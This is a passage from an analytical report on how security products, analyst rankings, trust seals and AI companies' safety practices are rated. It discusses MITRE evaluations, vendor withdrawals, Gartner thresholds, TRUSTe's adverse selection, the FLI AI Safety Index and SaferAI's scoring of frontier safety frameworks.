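|---|---|---|
| Malicious events flagged | 45 of 50 (90%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Harmless events flagged | 15 | 4,950 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 75% | 1% |
| Time to check every alert | 5 hours | 417 hours |

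Product B scores best on detection, but working through its alerts would take one person more than ten weeks full time. TechSpective (2025) makes the same point about products that detect everything in the laboratory but overwhelm their users.

Publishing the number of alerts lets readers spot such a product, but it doesn't stop a vendor from submitting one. Techzine reports that in 2024 some vendors still used settings that turned all kinds of noise into alerts. Forrester thought the new measures made this harder to get away with. Both can be right, because readers who see only the vendor's headline won't see the alert count.

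The 2025 round was more useful. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced only a handful of detections for each scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds. A shorter list did not necessarily mean that a product had detected less, because some products combine related alerts into a single case. In a separate test that used only harmless activity, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked something they should have allowed.

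Sophos nonetheless advertised "100% detection coverage", which may be true, since detection and false positives are separate results. CrowdStrike advertised 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. Forrester's usual objection is weaker against that claim, because CrowdStrike's product also produced few alerts and was not among the three that blocked harmless activity. But CrowdStrike knew the test's general outline beforehand. MITRE had also dropped one of the seven protection tests because it was too hard to tell an attacker's actions from an administrator's legitimate ones.

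The most serious allegations about preparation come from Chelmo (2026), in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK Evals*. Chelmo, a marketing director at the security vendor Exabeam, writes that pressure to do well often leads to a "MITRE Mode", a version of a product tuned for the evaluation. He also alleges that in the 2023 round many vendors loaded a leaked copy of MITRE's testing tool into their products' databases of known threats. This would be gaming much like Qihoo's, but he names no vendors and gives no evidence. He proposes buying the ordinary version from a reseller and testing that.

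### Why vendors stopped taking part

MITRE depends on vendors to volunteer for its tests, and fewer have volunteered each year since 2022. Techzine's figures show how the results changed as vendors dropped out.

| Round | Attackers imitated | Vendors | Detection results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 | Average of 75% |
| 2023 | Turla | 29 | Average of 73% |
| 2024 | CL0P, LockBit and North Korean groups | 19 | Two-thirds of vendors below 50% |
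| 2025 | Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 11 | Average of almost 100% |

An average score can rise because weaker vendors leave, so the jump in 2025 does not mean that products became much better. Suppose 12 of 18 vendors score 40% and the other six score 95%, for an average of about 58%. If the 12 weaker vendors leave, the average rises to 95% without any change in the products. MITRE also uses different attackers every year, and its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, has warned against treating the evaluations as a measure of progress over time.

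Of the 19 vendors in MITRE's 2024 round, 11 were missing a year later, including Bitdefender, Cisco and Trellix (MITRE, 2024; MITRE, 2025). Eight stayed, and Acronis, CrowdStrike and Cyberani joined them. The departures of Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, which had all done well in earlier rounds, attracted the most attention.

All three gave similar reasons. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that staying out would let it concentrate on its Secure Future Initiative, an internal security programme, and on new products. SentinelOne (2025) wanted to have its engineers work on "customer-focused initiatives". Palo Alto Networks, which had taken part for six years, also cited its development priorities. In the same announcement it repeated its claim of 100% technique-level detection in the previous two rounds and listed good results from SE Labs and AV-Comparatives.

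Clancy acknowledged that the evaluations take a lot of vendors' time. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), he added that MITRE tries to make each round harder than the last and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". The 2025 round included attacks on cloud services for the first time. MITRE had also stopped holding the annual forum where vendors discussed the aims of the next test.

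A less flattering explanation is that a harder test had become less useful as marketing. A vendor that already advertises a 100% score cannot improve on it, and harder attacks and a published alert count make an embarrassing result more likely. Even a good result looks ordinary if several rivals also claim perfect scores. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily "for PR wins, not real security improvements". Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck saw them as a distraction from building better products.

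Gofman's employer took part in 2025 and competes with all three companies that left, so he is not a neutral source. CrowdStrike had itself missed the 2024 round. A Reddit user who claimed to work there suggested that the test came too soon after the company's faulty update caused computer failures worldwide that July.

The two explanations are hard to separate because vendors weigh what a test requires against what they expect to gain from it, including publicity. A company could truthfully say that its engineers had more important work to do, even if it withdrew because another perfect score would no longer help sell its products. No public evidence shows that Microsoft, SentinelOne or Palo Alto Networks expected a poor result.

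Withdrawal affects buyers much as rating shopping does, although a vendor that withdraws before the test has no official result to hide. But once MITRE has announced the attackers, a vendor can imitate their methods in its own laboratory and estimate how it would do. Buyers then see results mainly from vendors that expected to do well. They also can't safely assume that an absent vendor has a poor product, because some are too busy to take part.

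Gartner avoids this problem by rating vendors that refuse to cooperate, and NSS Labs tried to do the same with CrowdStrike. This would be harder for MITRE because its method relies on vendors to install and explain their products. Testing a badly configured product can give wrong results, as NSS Labs' apology to CrowdStrike showed.

### MITRE's changes for 2026

MITRE has tried to win vendors back while taking some control away from them. Clancy promised to revive the forum, and in February 2026 MITRE set up an advisory council for ATT&CK that includes people from security companies. An event notice from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026), advertised the next evaluation as having "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results".

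A single scoring framework could end the competing claims of 100%, if MITRE publishes the scores in a form that buyers can compare. The phrase "no vendor-controlled results" suggests tighter limits on what vendors can adjust or select, but the notice does not explain it. These changes may also make the evaluation less attractive to the vendors MITRE wants back, because they could previously choose their best number and would now have to accept MITRE's.

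MITRE released its 2024 and 2025 results in the second week of December. If it keeps to that timetable, the 2026 results will come out in mid-December. At least one smaller vendor, Field Effect (2026), announced in May that it was taking part in the 2026 evaluations "without artificial optimization". The number of large vendors that return will be a better test of MITRE's changes than the scores.

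### SE Labs' alternative

Several large vendors, including Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, have meanwhile joined PIVOT, a new test that SE Labs launched publicly on 15 September 2026. Testing began in July and was due to end in October, with results to follow in January 2027, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026).

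SE Labs' PIVOT test, like MITRE's evaluations, imitates known groups of attackers, but SE Labs keeps more of its test secret. *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*, published by SE Labs, says the company will not reveal which groups it has chosen until testing is over. Vendors know the start and end dates but not when the attacks will come. SE Labs also asks for configurations like those ordinary customers use and rules out "artificial setups". SE Labs' *Inside the PIVOT Pilot* says that vendors in a trial run could not retune their products during the test, except by installing updates that went to all customers.

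SE Labs measures how far the attacker gets as well as what the product detects. A product that detects an intruder but lets them take over more machines scores lower than one that stops the intrusion early. This addresses one weakness of counting detections by giving more weight to the steps that let the attack continue.

These rules would make a "MITRE Mode" much less useful. Palo Alto Networks left an evaluation whose attackers it knew and a year later entered one without knowing the attackers, though it had been able to practise first. This is evidence against the idea that large vendors simply avoid difficult tests.

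Vendors practiced in a trial run whose results SE Labs agreed to keep private. According to SE Labs, the participants included Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Trend Micro. Cisco and Trend Micro are not among the vendors that SE Labs has since named for the public test. That list may be incomplete, and either company could have stayed out for reasons unrelated to its trial results. But when a private trial comes before a voluntary public test, vendors can see how they perform before deciding whether to enter.

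SE Labs explains in *Public and private testing* that it funds its comparative tests by selling consultancy to security vendors. It refuses to let a vendor sponsor a comparison with that vendor's rivals, and vendors who enter a group test must agree beforehand to publication. This commitment, one of the remedies Bolton and colleagues proposed for credit ratings, prevents a vendor from hiding a bad result once the test has started.

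SE Labs' rules for tests of a single product are looser. The vendor pays, sees the result, and decides whether to publish the report. SE Labs also runs private projects in which its staff attack a product while the vendor's developers adjust it. SE Labs doesn't publish reports on these projects, because it has helped the product do well. But the same vendor may later enter a public test with engineers who have learned how SE Labs attacks. Their knowledge could improve customers' protection as well as the score, and outsiders would have trouble telling how much it had improved each.

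SE Labs runs PIVOT itself, and its public description mentions no entry fee and no separate governing body. Entry was initially by invitation, so SE Labs also chose which vendors buyers could compare. As an outside check, it gives the underlying evidence to analysts at Gartner and Forrester before publication. They could catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from the data. They are less likely to catch a badly chosen attack or a misconfigured product, because they examine SE Labs' records but don't repeat its tests, whereas the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. Gartner and Forrester also earn money from vendors, although they have less reason than SE Labs to defend this test.

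### A test with a pass mark

AV-Comparatives, one of the laboratories that exposed Qihoo, presents its results in a form that buyers can use more quickly. Its annual enterprise test measures how well products prevent and respond to multi-stage attacks. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reported in September that 11 of 14 products had passed. DoNews' *AV-Comparatives 2026企业防护测试揭晓*, a machine-written summary in Chinese, adds that the test began in May and used 50 attack scenarios, some built with the help of AI, and that the 11 products that passed each scored at least 92%.

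A buyer can act on a pass or fail without studying hundreds of steps, and a vendor has less freedom to invent its own score. The three failures also show that the test could separate products, which the average of almost 100% in MITRE's 2025 round does not show. But 79% of the entrants earned the certificate, so it mainly helps a buyer rule out the other three and does not help them choose among the 11 that passed. According to DoNews, all 11 received the title "Certified Leader".

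With only fifty scenarios, luck can also determine whether a product near the pass mark passes. If the score were simply the share of attacks stopped and the pass mark were 92%, a product would need to stop 46 of the 50. One that stops 95% of such attacks in the long run would pass about 90% of the time, and one that stops 88% would pass about 27% of the time. AV-Comparatives combines several measurements, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a narrow pass or failure may not mean much.

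AV-Comparatives says vendors can enter its public test series for free. It earns money from commissioned work, consultancy after the tests and licences to use its logos, and it also receives public subsidies. Free entry removes one barrier for small vendors, but the laboratory has limited room and chooses which products to test. As with Gartner's reprints, only vendors that did well buy the logo licences, so a laboratory with a lower pass mark will have more potential customers.

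Vendors can still make a certificate sound better than it is in their advertising. Bitdefender (2026) announced its pass under the words "100% Prevention and Near-Perfect Detection Rates". It chose the most flattering part of its result, much as vendors do with MITRE's data. A reader would need the laboratory's full report to see what the figure covers and how many other products matched it.

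## Whether rankings favour large vendors and predict quality

A small vendor can enter AV-Comparatives' public tests for free, but it can't get onto a Magic Quadrant if its sales are too low, however good its product is. Size can also matter when analysts score vendors and when buyers shortlist only Leaders. The sales requirement, the scoring and the shortlisting could each increase market concentration.

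### Revenue thresholds

Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects records from across an organisation's systems and searches them for signs of an attack. To appear in Gartner's *Magic Quadrant for Security Information and Event Management* (2025), a vendor needed more than $85 million in annual revenue from the cloud version of its product or 500 customers using that version. At least a quarter of the revenue or customers had to come from outside its home region. The vendor also had to host the product in more than three regions and show marketing activity in at least two.

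$85 million is about 1.25% of the SIEM market, which was worth $6.8 billion in 2024. A vendor of that size is not very large, but few start-ups reach it. Gartner mentioned three companies that did not meet its commercial criteria, Anvilogic, Panther and Hunters, and recommended Hunters to buyers who want predictable costs.

Gartner raised its requirements for revenue, customers and global reach that year because some larger vendors had joined for the first time. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Datadog and Graylog entered the chart, and nine vendors left it. None had left the year before, according to Spotlight's *Magic Quadrant for Security Information and Event Management*. Three of the nine failed only the commercial requirements, three only the functional ones, and three both.

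This is fairly direct evidence that the arrival of large vendors can push smaller ones off a chart. But Gartner did not say how many of the nine would have met the old thresholds. IBM, one of those that left on functional grounds, is larger than most of the vendors that stayed.

The requirements are also high in endpoint protection, the software that protects laptops and other devices. Spotlight's *Magic Quadrant for Endpoint Protection* summarises Gartner's 2026 criteria, which 12 vendors met. A vendor needs at least 10 million protected devices, and 500,000 licences in accounts with more than 500 licences each. Gartner also excludes a vendor with more than 60% of its enterprise customers in one region, unless that region is North America or Europe.

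Another endpoint requirement, more closely related to product quality, is that vendors must have taken part in at least two public tests of enterprise products in the previous 24 months. As Spotlight describes the rule, vendors don't have to do well in these tests, but it still gives a vendor that leaves MITRE's evaluations a reason to enter others.

The details of a threshold affect which small vendors it excludes. Carter (2017), in *How Trustworthy is the Gartner Magic Quadrant?*, complained about a new $40 million revenue requirement for business communications software, but vendors could also qualify by growing 50% in a year, which a young company can do while it is still small. The SIEM chart's alternative requirement of 500 customers helps a vendor with many small accounts, but not a start-up with 30 large ones.

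### Criteria that reward size

Gartner publishes the weights for its SIEM chart only as High, Medium or Low. On the Ability to Execute axis, the product gets a High weight, but so does sales execution, which is judged partly on the vendor's revenue and number of customers. If High counted twice as much as Medium, the product would make up 20% of the axis, sales execution another 20%, and the vendor's viability 10%. Gartner also says that Leaders typically have a relatively high market share, strong revenue growth, or both.

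Rich Mogull, the former Gartner security analyst who denied that vendors can buy a position, thinks criteria like these explain why big companies score well. They have experienced sales teams and more support staff, and can solve some problems by assigning more people to them. But he says this doesn't mean their products work better, and that start-ups tend to do better on vision. Another former Gartner analyst says in Security Boulevard's *SIEM Startups and the Myth Reality of IT Inertia* (2025) that positions "usually reflect customer realities" and that some prominent vendors have probably never paid Gartner anything. This analyst now works for a very large company, and the view that large vendors earn their places suits that employer.

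Buyers have good reasons to care about a vendor's size and finances. After Exabeam merged with its rival LogRhythm in July 2024, it discontinued LogRhythm's Axon product. Axon's customers had to plan for a replacement, regardless of how well Axon had detected attacks. A viability score is meant to warn buyers of this kind of risk.

However, size does not guarantee a good position. Six of the 17 vendors on the 2025 SIEM chart were Leaders: Exabeam, Google, Gurucul, Microsoft, Securonix and Cisco's Splunk. Gurucul and Securonix are specialists, and Gartner credited Gurucul's "singular focus on SIEM technology" for its rapid innovation. Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet, both much larger, were only Challengers, and Huawei was a Niche Player. On the 2026 endpoint chart, Broadcom was a Niche Player even though its size and funding counted among its strengths, according to the software distributor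 Softprom.

These placements show that the biggest vendors don't always rank highest. They don't show whether large vendors rank higher than their products deserve. Testing that would require comparing the positions with an independent measure of protection, such as results from a test that every vendor on the chart had taken.

### Buyers who shortlist only Leaders

Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Ten vendors with 10% each give an index of 1,000, while a monopoly gives 10,000.

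Suppose those ten vendors are equally good, but a ranking names four of them as Leaders. Some buyers then choose only among the four, and the rest choose evenly among all ten.

| Buyers who consider only Leaders | Share of each Leader | Share of each other vendor | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 13% | 8% | 1,060 |
| 40% | 16% | 6% | 1,240 |
| 60% | 19% | 4% | 1,540 |
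| 100% | 25% | 0% | 2,500 |

When 60% of buyers consider only Leaders, a Leader sells almost five times as much as an equally good rival. The index rises with the square of the share of such buyers, so it changes little unless the share is large. The effect is weaker when there are more Leaders. According to Spotlight, six of the 12 vendors on the 2026 endpoint chart were Leaders. If 60% of buyers considered only those six, and the 12 vendors were otherwise equal, the index would rise from 833 to 1,133.

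The illustration assumes that buyers would spread their purchases evenly without the ranking. If buyers who consider only Leaders would have bought from those companies anyway, the ranking has not affected their purchases.

Some buyers do shortlist this way. Influencer Relations' *Magic Quadrant* says that some have a formal rule admitting only Leaders, while others quietly drop a vendor whose position looks poor. The same consultancy's *Equipping Sales for the MQ Effect* adds that the chart can keep a vendor from bidding at all. The consultancy does not estimate how often this happens, and it sells advice to vendors worried about their positions. Gartner itself advises against the practice, telling readers that concentrating on Leaders "isn't always the best course of action" and that a Niche Player may suit them better.

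The available figures suggest that 60% is too high for the software market as a whole. In a post from about 2015, Influencer Relations cited Gartner's chief executive as saying that the company served only about 20% of the world's enterprises with revenue of $1 billion or more, although reprints reach many other readers. Gartner Digital Markets' *How Software Buyers Make Their Purchase List* reports a 2025 survey of 3,500 software buyers, in which customer reviews were the most influential source for shortlisting, at 41%. Recommendations from professional associations or industry experts came next, at 39%, and some respondents may have counted analysts among those experts. But the survey covered every kind of business software and included companies with as few as five employees. Large organisations that buy security products may rely on Gartner much more, and they also spend much more.

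### Evidence from funding and sales

The best available study of what Gartner's recognition does for a company is *From Signalling to Endorsement* (Klus, 2020), which concerns financial technology. It examined the Cool Vendor award, which Gartner's analysts gave to innovative young companies. Klus matched each of 88 winners with a company that had not won but was similar in age, number of staff and home country, choosing from 3,530 companies in Crunchbase, a database of start-ups.

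The winners had raised about twice as much money as their matches. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 88 pairs, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% more to almost four times as much. Before matching, the winners had raised nearly four times as much as the other companies. Matching on just three characteristics reduced the gap that far, so matching on others, such as the founders' experience, might reduce it further.

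The totals also include money that winners had raised before the award. To check whether well-funded companies were more likely to win, Klus removed the 41 winners that had raised money afterwards. The other 47 did not differ significantly from their matches, and he concluded that funding had not brought them the award. But a comparison of 47 companies can easily miss a real difference. It also leaves out the winners that investors funded after the award, which may already have been the strongest companies.

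Winners' accounts suggest a smaller effect on funding. Influencer Relations' *Gartner's Cool Vendors says winning boosts sales* surveyed 232 executives of winning companies, and around 60% saw no effect on their ability to attract funding. However, 65% reported a noticeable effect on commercial success, and almost a third credited the award with at least 5% of their growth. Companies that benefited may have been more willing to answer, and executives can only guess how much they would have grown without the award.

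These findings support the argument that analysts help unknown companies get noticed. Executives told Klus that anyone can make an attractive website, so investors and recruits look for outside validation. Norwest, an investment firm, says in *Gartner 101 for Cybersecurity Startups* (October 2024) that favourable coverage can help a security start-up raise money at a higher valuation and attract buyers. A Leader's position may be worth more to Gurucul than to Microsoft, which buyers already know.

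Gartner's Cool Vendor award for newcomers once went to private businesses with revenue under $100 million, according to Influencer Relations' *How valuable is analyst endorsement to Hot and Cool Vendors?*. Rockhold (2026) reports in *Gartner Expands Cool Vendor Eligibility, Focuses Criteria on Innovation* that Gartner has removed its size limits, so small vendors now compete with large ones. Recognition can also lead to a takeover. Larger companies had bought over 15% of the past winners that Influencer Relations identified, and Microsoft, Google and Juniper were among the active buyers.

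No published study appears to isolate the effect of rankings on security vendors' sales, share prices or chances of being acquired. A researcher could attempt this using Gartner's thresholds, by comparing vendors that barely qualified for a chart with similar vendors that barely missed it and checking whether their sales diverged afterwards. The main obstacles are that most small vendors don't publish their revenue and that very few fall close to the threshold in any one market.

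### Bundles, integration and takeovers

Security vendors can also grow for reasons other than rankings. Gartner reports that buyers are turning to bundles from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, which sell SIEM with their other products. A bundle can cost less to run because its parts already work together. Gartner also cautions that CrowdStrike's SIEM is most valuable to customers who use its other products, and that Microsoft's can be expensive when it processes data from other companies' software. A customer who already has one of these suites would therefore have reason to buy more of it even if nobody published a ranking.

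Takeovers increase concentration directly. Cisco bought Splunk in March 2024, and Palo Alto Networks gained SIEM customers by acquiring the cloud version of IBM's QRadar. If two of the ten equal vendors in the illustration merged, the concentration index would rise from 1,000 to 1,200. For a ranking to raise it as much, about 37% of buyers would have to consider only the four Leaders.

Rankings and bundles may also reinforce each other. In its 2025 SIEM chart, Gartner gives vendors credit if their SIEM product works well with their other products, because customers want simpler systems. Large vendors can offer this integration more easily, and a better position on the chart then helps them sell the bundle. Even with good sales data, it would be hard to tell how much of the resulting growth came from the ranking.

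### Mergers among the raters

The analyst industry is concentrated too. In *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, Pollock and Williams describe Gartner as the clear leader of a $6 billion industry with several hundred firms. The $6 billion figure is out of date, since Gartner alone took in almost $6.5 billion in 2025.

Gartner grew partly by buying competitors. It acquired the research firm Infocorp in 1987 and later Dataquest, one of 30 companies it bought or invested in over eight years, according to a copy of Gartner's Wikipedia article hosted by PrivacyTools. It bought another large rival, META Group, in 2005. Forrester bought Giga Information Group in 2003 and SiriusDecisions in 2019.

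A reader commenting on IIAR's *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously* (2012) wrote that Burton, which Gartner bought, got no more than 20% of its revenue from vendors and still limited this income under Gartner. When a large firm acquires a rater like this, buyers may lose an alternative with weaker ties to vendors. But the evidence from credit rating agencies is mixed on whether having more raters produces better ratings.

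Customer review sites have also consolidated. MarTech's *B2B software marketing takes a turn with consolidation of review sites* reports that Gartner sold Capterra, Software Advice and GetApp to a competitor, G2, but kept its own Peer Insights site. According to G2's *GDM Content Policy*, G2 has collected reviews for all four of its sites through a single process since 4 November 2026, so a buyer who finds the same opinion on several of them has weaker confirmation than before.

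### When a seal attracted the wrong websites

A ranking that favours large vendors could still be useful if highly rated products later performed better. Testing this requires a record of performance that the rater does not control. Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard, had such a record for website seals, the badges that sites display as a sign that visitors can trust them. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged the websites it certified.

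*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site's sign-up form a different email address and counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded programs from the sites, installed them on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Visitors could not easily find out how many emails a site would send or whether its programs contained spyware before using it.

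Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, against 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. The great majority of certified sites were trustworthy, but the seal should still have made a visitor more cautious.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the least trustworthy sites are the most eager to get a seal. A dishonest site gains a lot from looking trustworthy, so it will apply if the standards are low enough. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold one than untrustworthy sites. If 2.5% of all sites are bad, and 10% of bad sites and 5% of good ones have the seal, a visitor who sees it faces a 4.9% chance of being on a bad site.

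Edelman suggests that some visitors are slow to learn to ignore such a seal and others never learn. An issuer can therefore build a reputation by certifying good companies and lose it only gradually after admitting worse ones. The competing seal BBBOnline had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that it provided a positive but limited signal. He describes both issuers as dependent on the companies they certified, so charging those companies does not by itself make a certificate worthless.

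TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that the rest all had to make changes first. It argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes judged sites too harshly. This objection is fair, because a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules on disclosure and consent. But most visitors probably took the seal to mean more than that. TRUSTe also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on its list by mistake and had never been certified, and that two others were no longer in its programme. Edelman disclosed that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, whose data he used.

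The US consumer protection regulator, the FTC (2015), later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and its chief executive called the problems isolated and said that it had carried out most of its reviews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The case supports Edelman's view that TRUSTe did too little checking, but it doesn't prove his explanation.

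The seal attracted weak candidates, while MITRE's harder tests may have discouraged them. Readers therefore need to know how hard a rating is to get before drawing conclusions from who has it.

### Security scores and breaches

Bitsight and SecurityScorecard score organisations' own security, largely from what they can observe over the internet, such as outdated software. Customers use the scores to judge suppliers, and insurers use them to judge applicants. The scores can be checked against actual breaches, and both companies have advertised findings that organisations with poor scores suffer more breaches. Such findings deserve more scrutiny when the company selling the score produces or commissions them.

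An organisation's size can distort the comparison. A large company has more machines on which a scanner can find faults, more data to steal, and often a stronger legal duty to disclose a breach. Scores might seem to predict breaches while mostly measuring size. A fair study would compare organisations of similar size. It would also use scores from before any of the breaches, because the scoring company might lower a victim's score after an attack.

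Even an accurate score may be little help in judging a single supplier. Suppose 1% of the best-scored organisations and 5% of the worst-scored suffer a breach in a given year. An insurer with thousands of customers could use that fivefold difference to set its prices. But 95% of the worst-scored organisations would have no breach that year, so a buyer who rejected one of them would usually not have avoided a breach.

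## Scorecards of AI companies' safety practices

Insurers can check security scores against a record of breaches. Nobody has a comparable record for the worst harms that AI companies' safety work aims to prevent, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Outside raters therefore rely mostly on what the companies publish about their precautions. One scorecard collects grades from a panel of experts, another scores written promises, and a third counts disclosures.

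### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators), including tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers
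- current harms (9), including benchmark scores, privacy, serious incidents and military use
- safety frameworks (4), the companies' published policies for finding and limiting severe risks
- existential safety (4), meaning plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability (4), including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing (10), including voluntary commitments and positions on regulation

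The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Seven volunteer reviewers then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

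| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 |

The letter grades exaggerate some of the differences. The institute appears to round down, so xAI fails with 0.65 because a D− is worth 0.7. If it rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would get a B− and only Mistral would fail. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, though the institute's text lists its grade as a C+ in one place.

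Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, but reviewers chose how to weight the indicators within each domain. If they weighted them equally, one existential safety indicator would count for about 4% of a company's score and one information sharing indicator for less than 2%. Readers cannot tell what weights any reviewer used, whereas Gartner at least publishes rough weights for its SIEM chart.

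The institute also keeps individual grades confidential. That may make it easier for reviewers to grade a powerful company harshly, but it hides disagreement. A C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. The institute mentions one split, over companies that publish almost nothing about governance. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

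Averaging can also hide a serious criticism. Anthropic got the best grade for current harms, a B−, although reviewers criticised its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led the evidence gathering, said that even a mistake by Anthropic's model in that strike would not have crossed the company's red lines. The red lines restrict kinds of use, not outcomes, so a company can follow its policy and still contribute to serious harm.

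The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition, covered six companies. Between the two latest editions, four companies' grades fell and one rose. Some of that movement may be due to changes in the index itself, because the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C could reflect a very small change.

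### A rater that also campaigns

The index's published method includes no fee from the rated companies, so it avoids the usual pay-to-play conflict. It also rates companies that decline its survey, which avoids the withdrawals that weakened MITRE's evaluations.

The institute has a different interest in the results because it also campaigns on AI policy, and low grades support its argument that companies cannot regulate themselves. In February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation. It also promotes an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, share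 the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

The institute leaves the grading to reviewers, whom it says it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw. But it chose the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. A general preference for strict standards would lower every company's grade but leave the ranking much the same.

Two of the information sharing indicators could also affect the ranking. They record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the superintelligence statement. With equal weights, they would together be worth at most 0.13 points. That is far too little to explain Anthropic's lead over Meta, but more than the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that Z.ai answered the survey and that its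 chief executive signed the statement.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts. Mistral's models are "open weight", meaning customers can download them, adapt them and add their own safety controls. The complaint has some basis, because one indicator is whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But an open-weight developer can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral had not done so.

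Wealth may also matter. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that the top three companies might be good at safety because they are American, or because they are the richest and have worked on it longest, but he declined to guess which. A rich company can hire people to do safety research and others to document it, and a rating based on documents rewards both.

### Scoring what companies promise

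SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, examined companies' frontier safety frameworks in much more detail. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. An earlier SaferAI rating had used all of a company's public documents. The researchers narrowed the scope partly because larger companies publish more, which could have given them an advantage.

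Each framework's score is based on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. One criterion asks whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. On each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% for a partial answer, 50% for a moderate one, and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

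Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the researchers took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risks for decades.

Stelling and colleagues combined the highest score on each criterion into a "peer ceiling" of 54%, to show that companies could do better by adopting practices already in use elsewhere. This figure probably overstates what is achievable, because scoring involves judgement and the highest of twelve scores is more likely than the others to include an error in the company's favour. The same problem arises when a vendor publishes only its best test result. Still, some gaps between companies are too large to be explained by scoring errors. The median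 company scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, while Anthropic scored 75%.

The assessment's best feature is that it explains all 780 of its judgements (12 companies on 65 criteria) in over 100,000 words, with quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement. A company that thinks a score is wrong can find the exact passage in dispute, whereas NetScout needed a lawsuit to learn how Gartner's analysts had adjusted their weights.

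Published reasons also help with a conflict of interest. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose in footnotes. Real Story Group's warning that analysts may be reluctant to criticise plans they helped to write applies here too. Even without favouritism, the framework is likely to contain the practices SaferAI looks for. Readers can at least compare G42's text with its scores.

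However, explanation cannot turn a promise into evidence of conduct, because a company might do more or less than it promises. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests. A company can also score well for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that outsiders cannot resolve them without independent audits.

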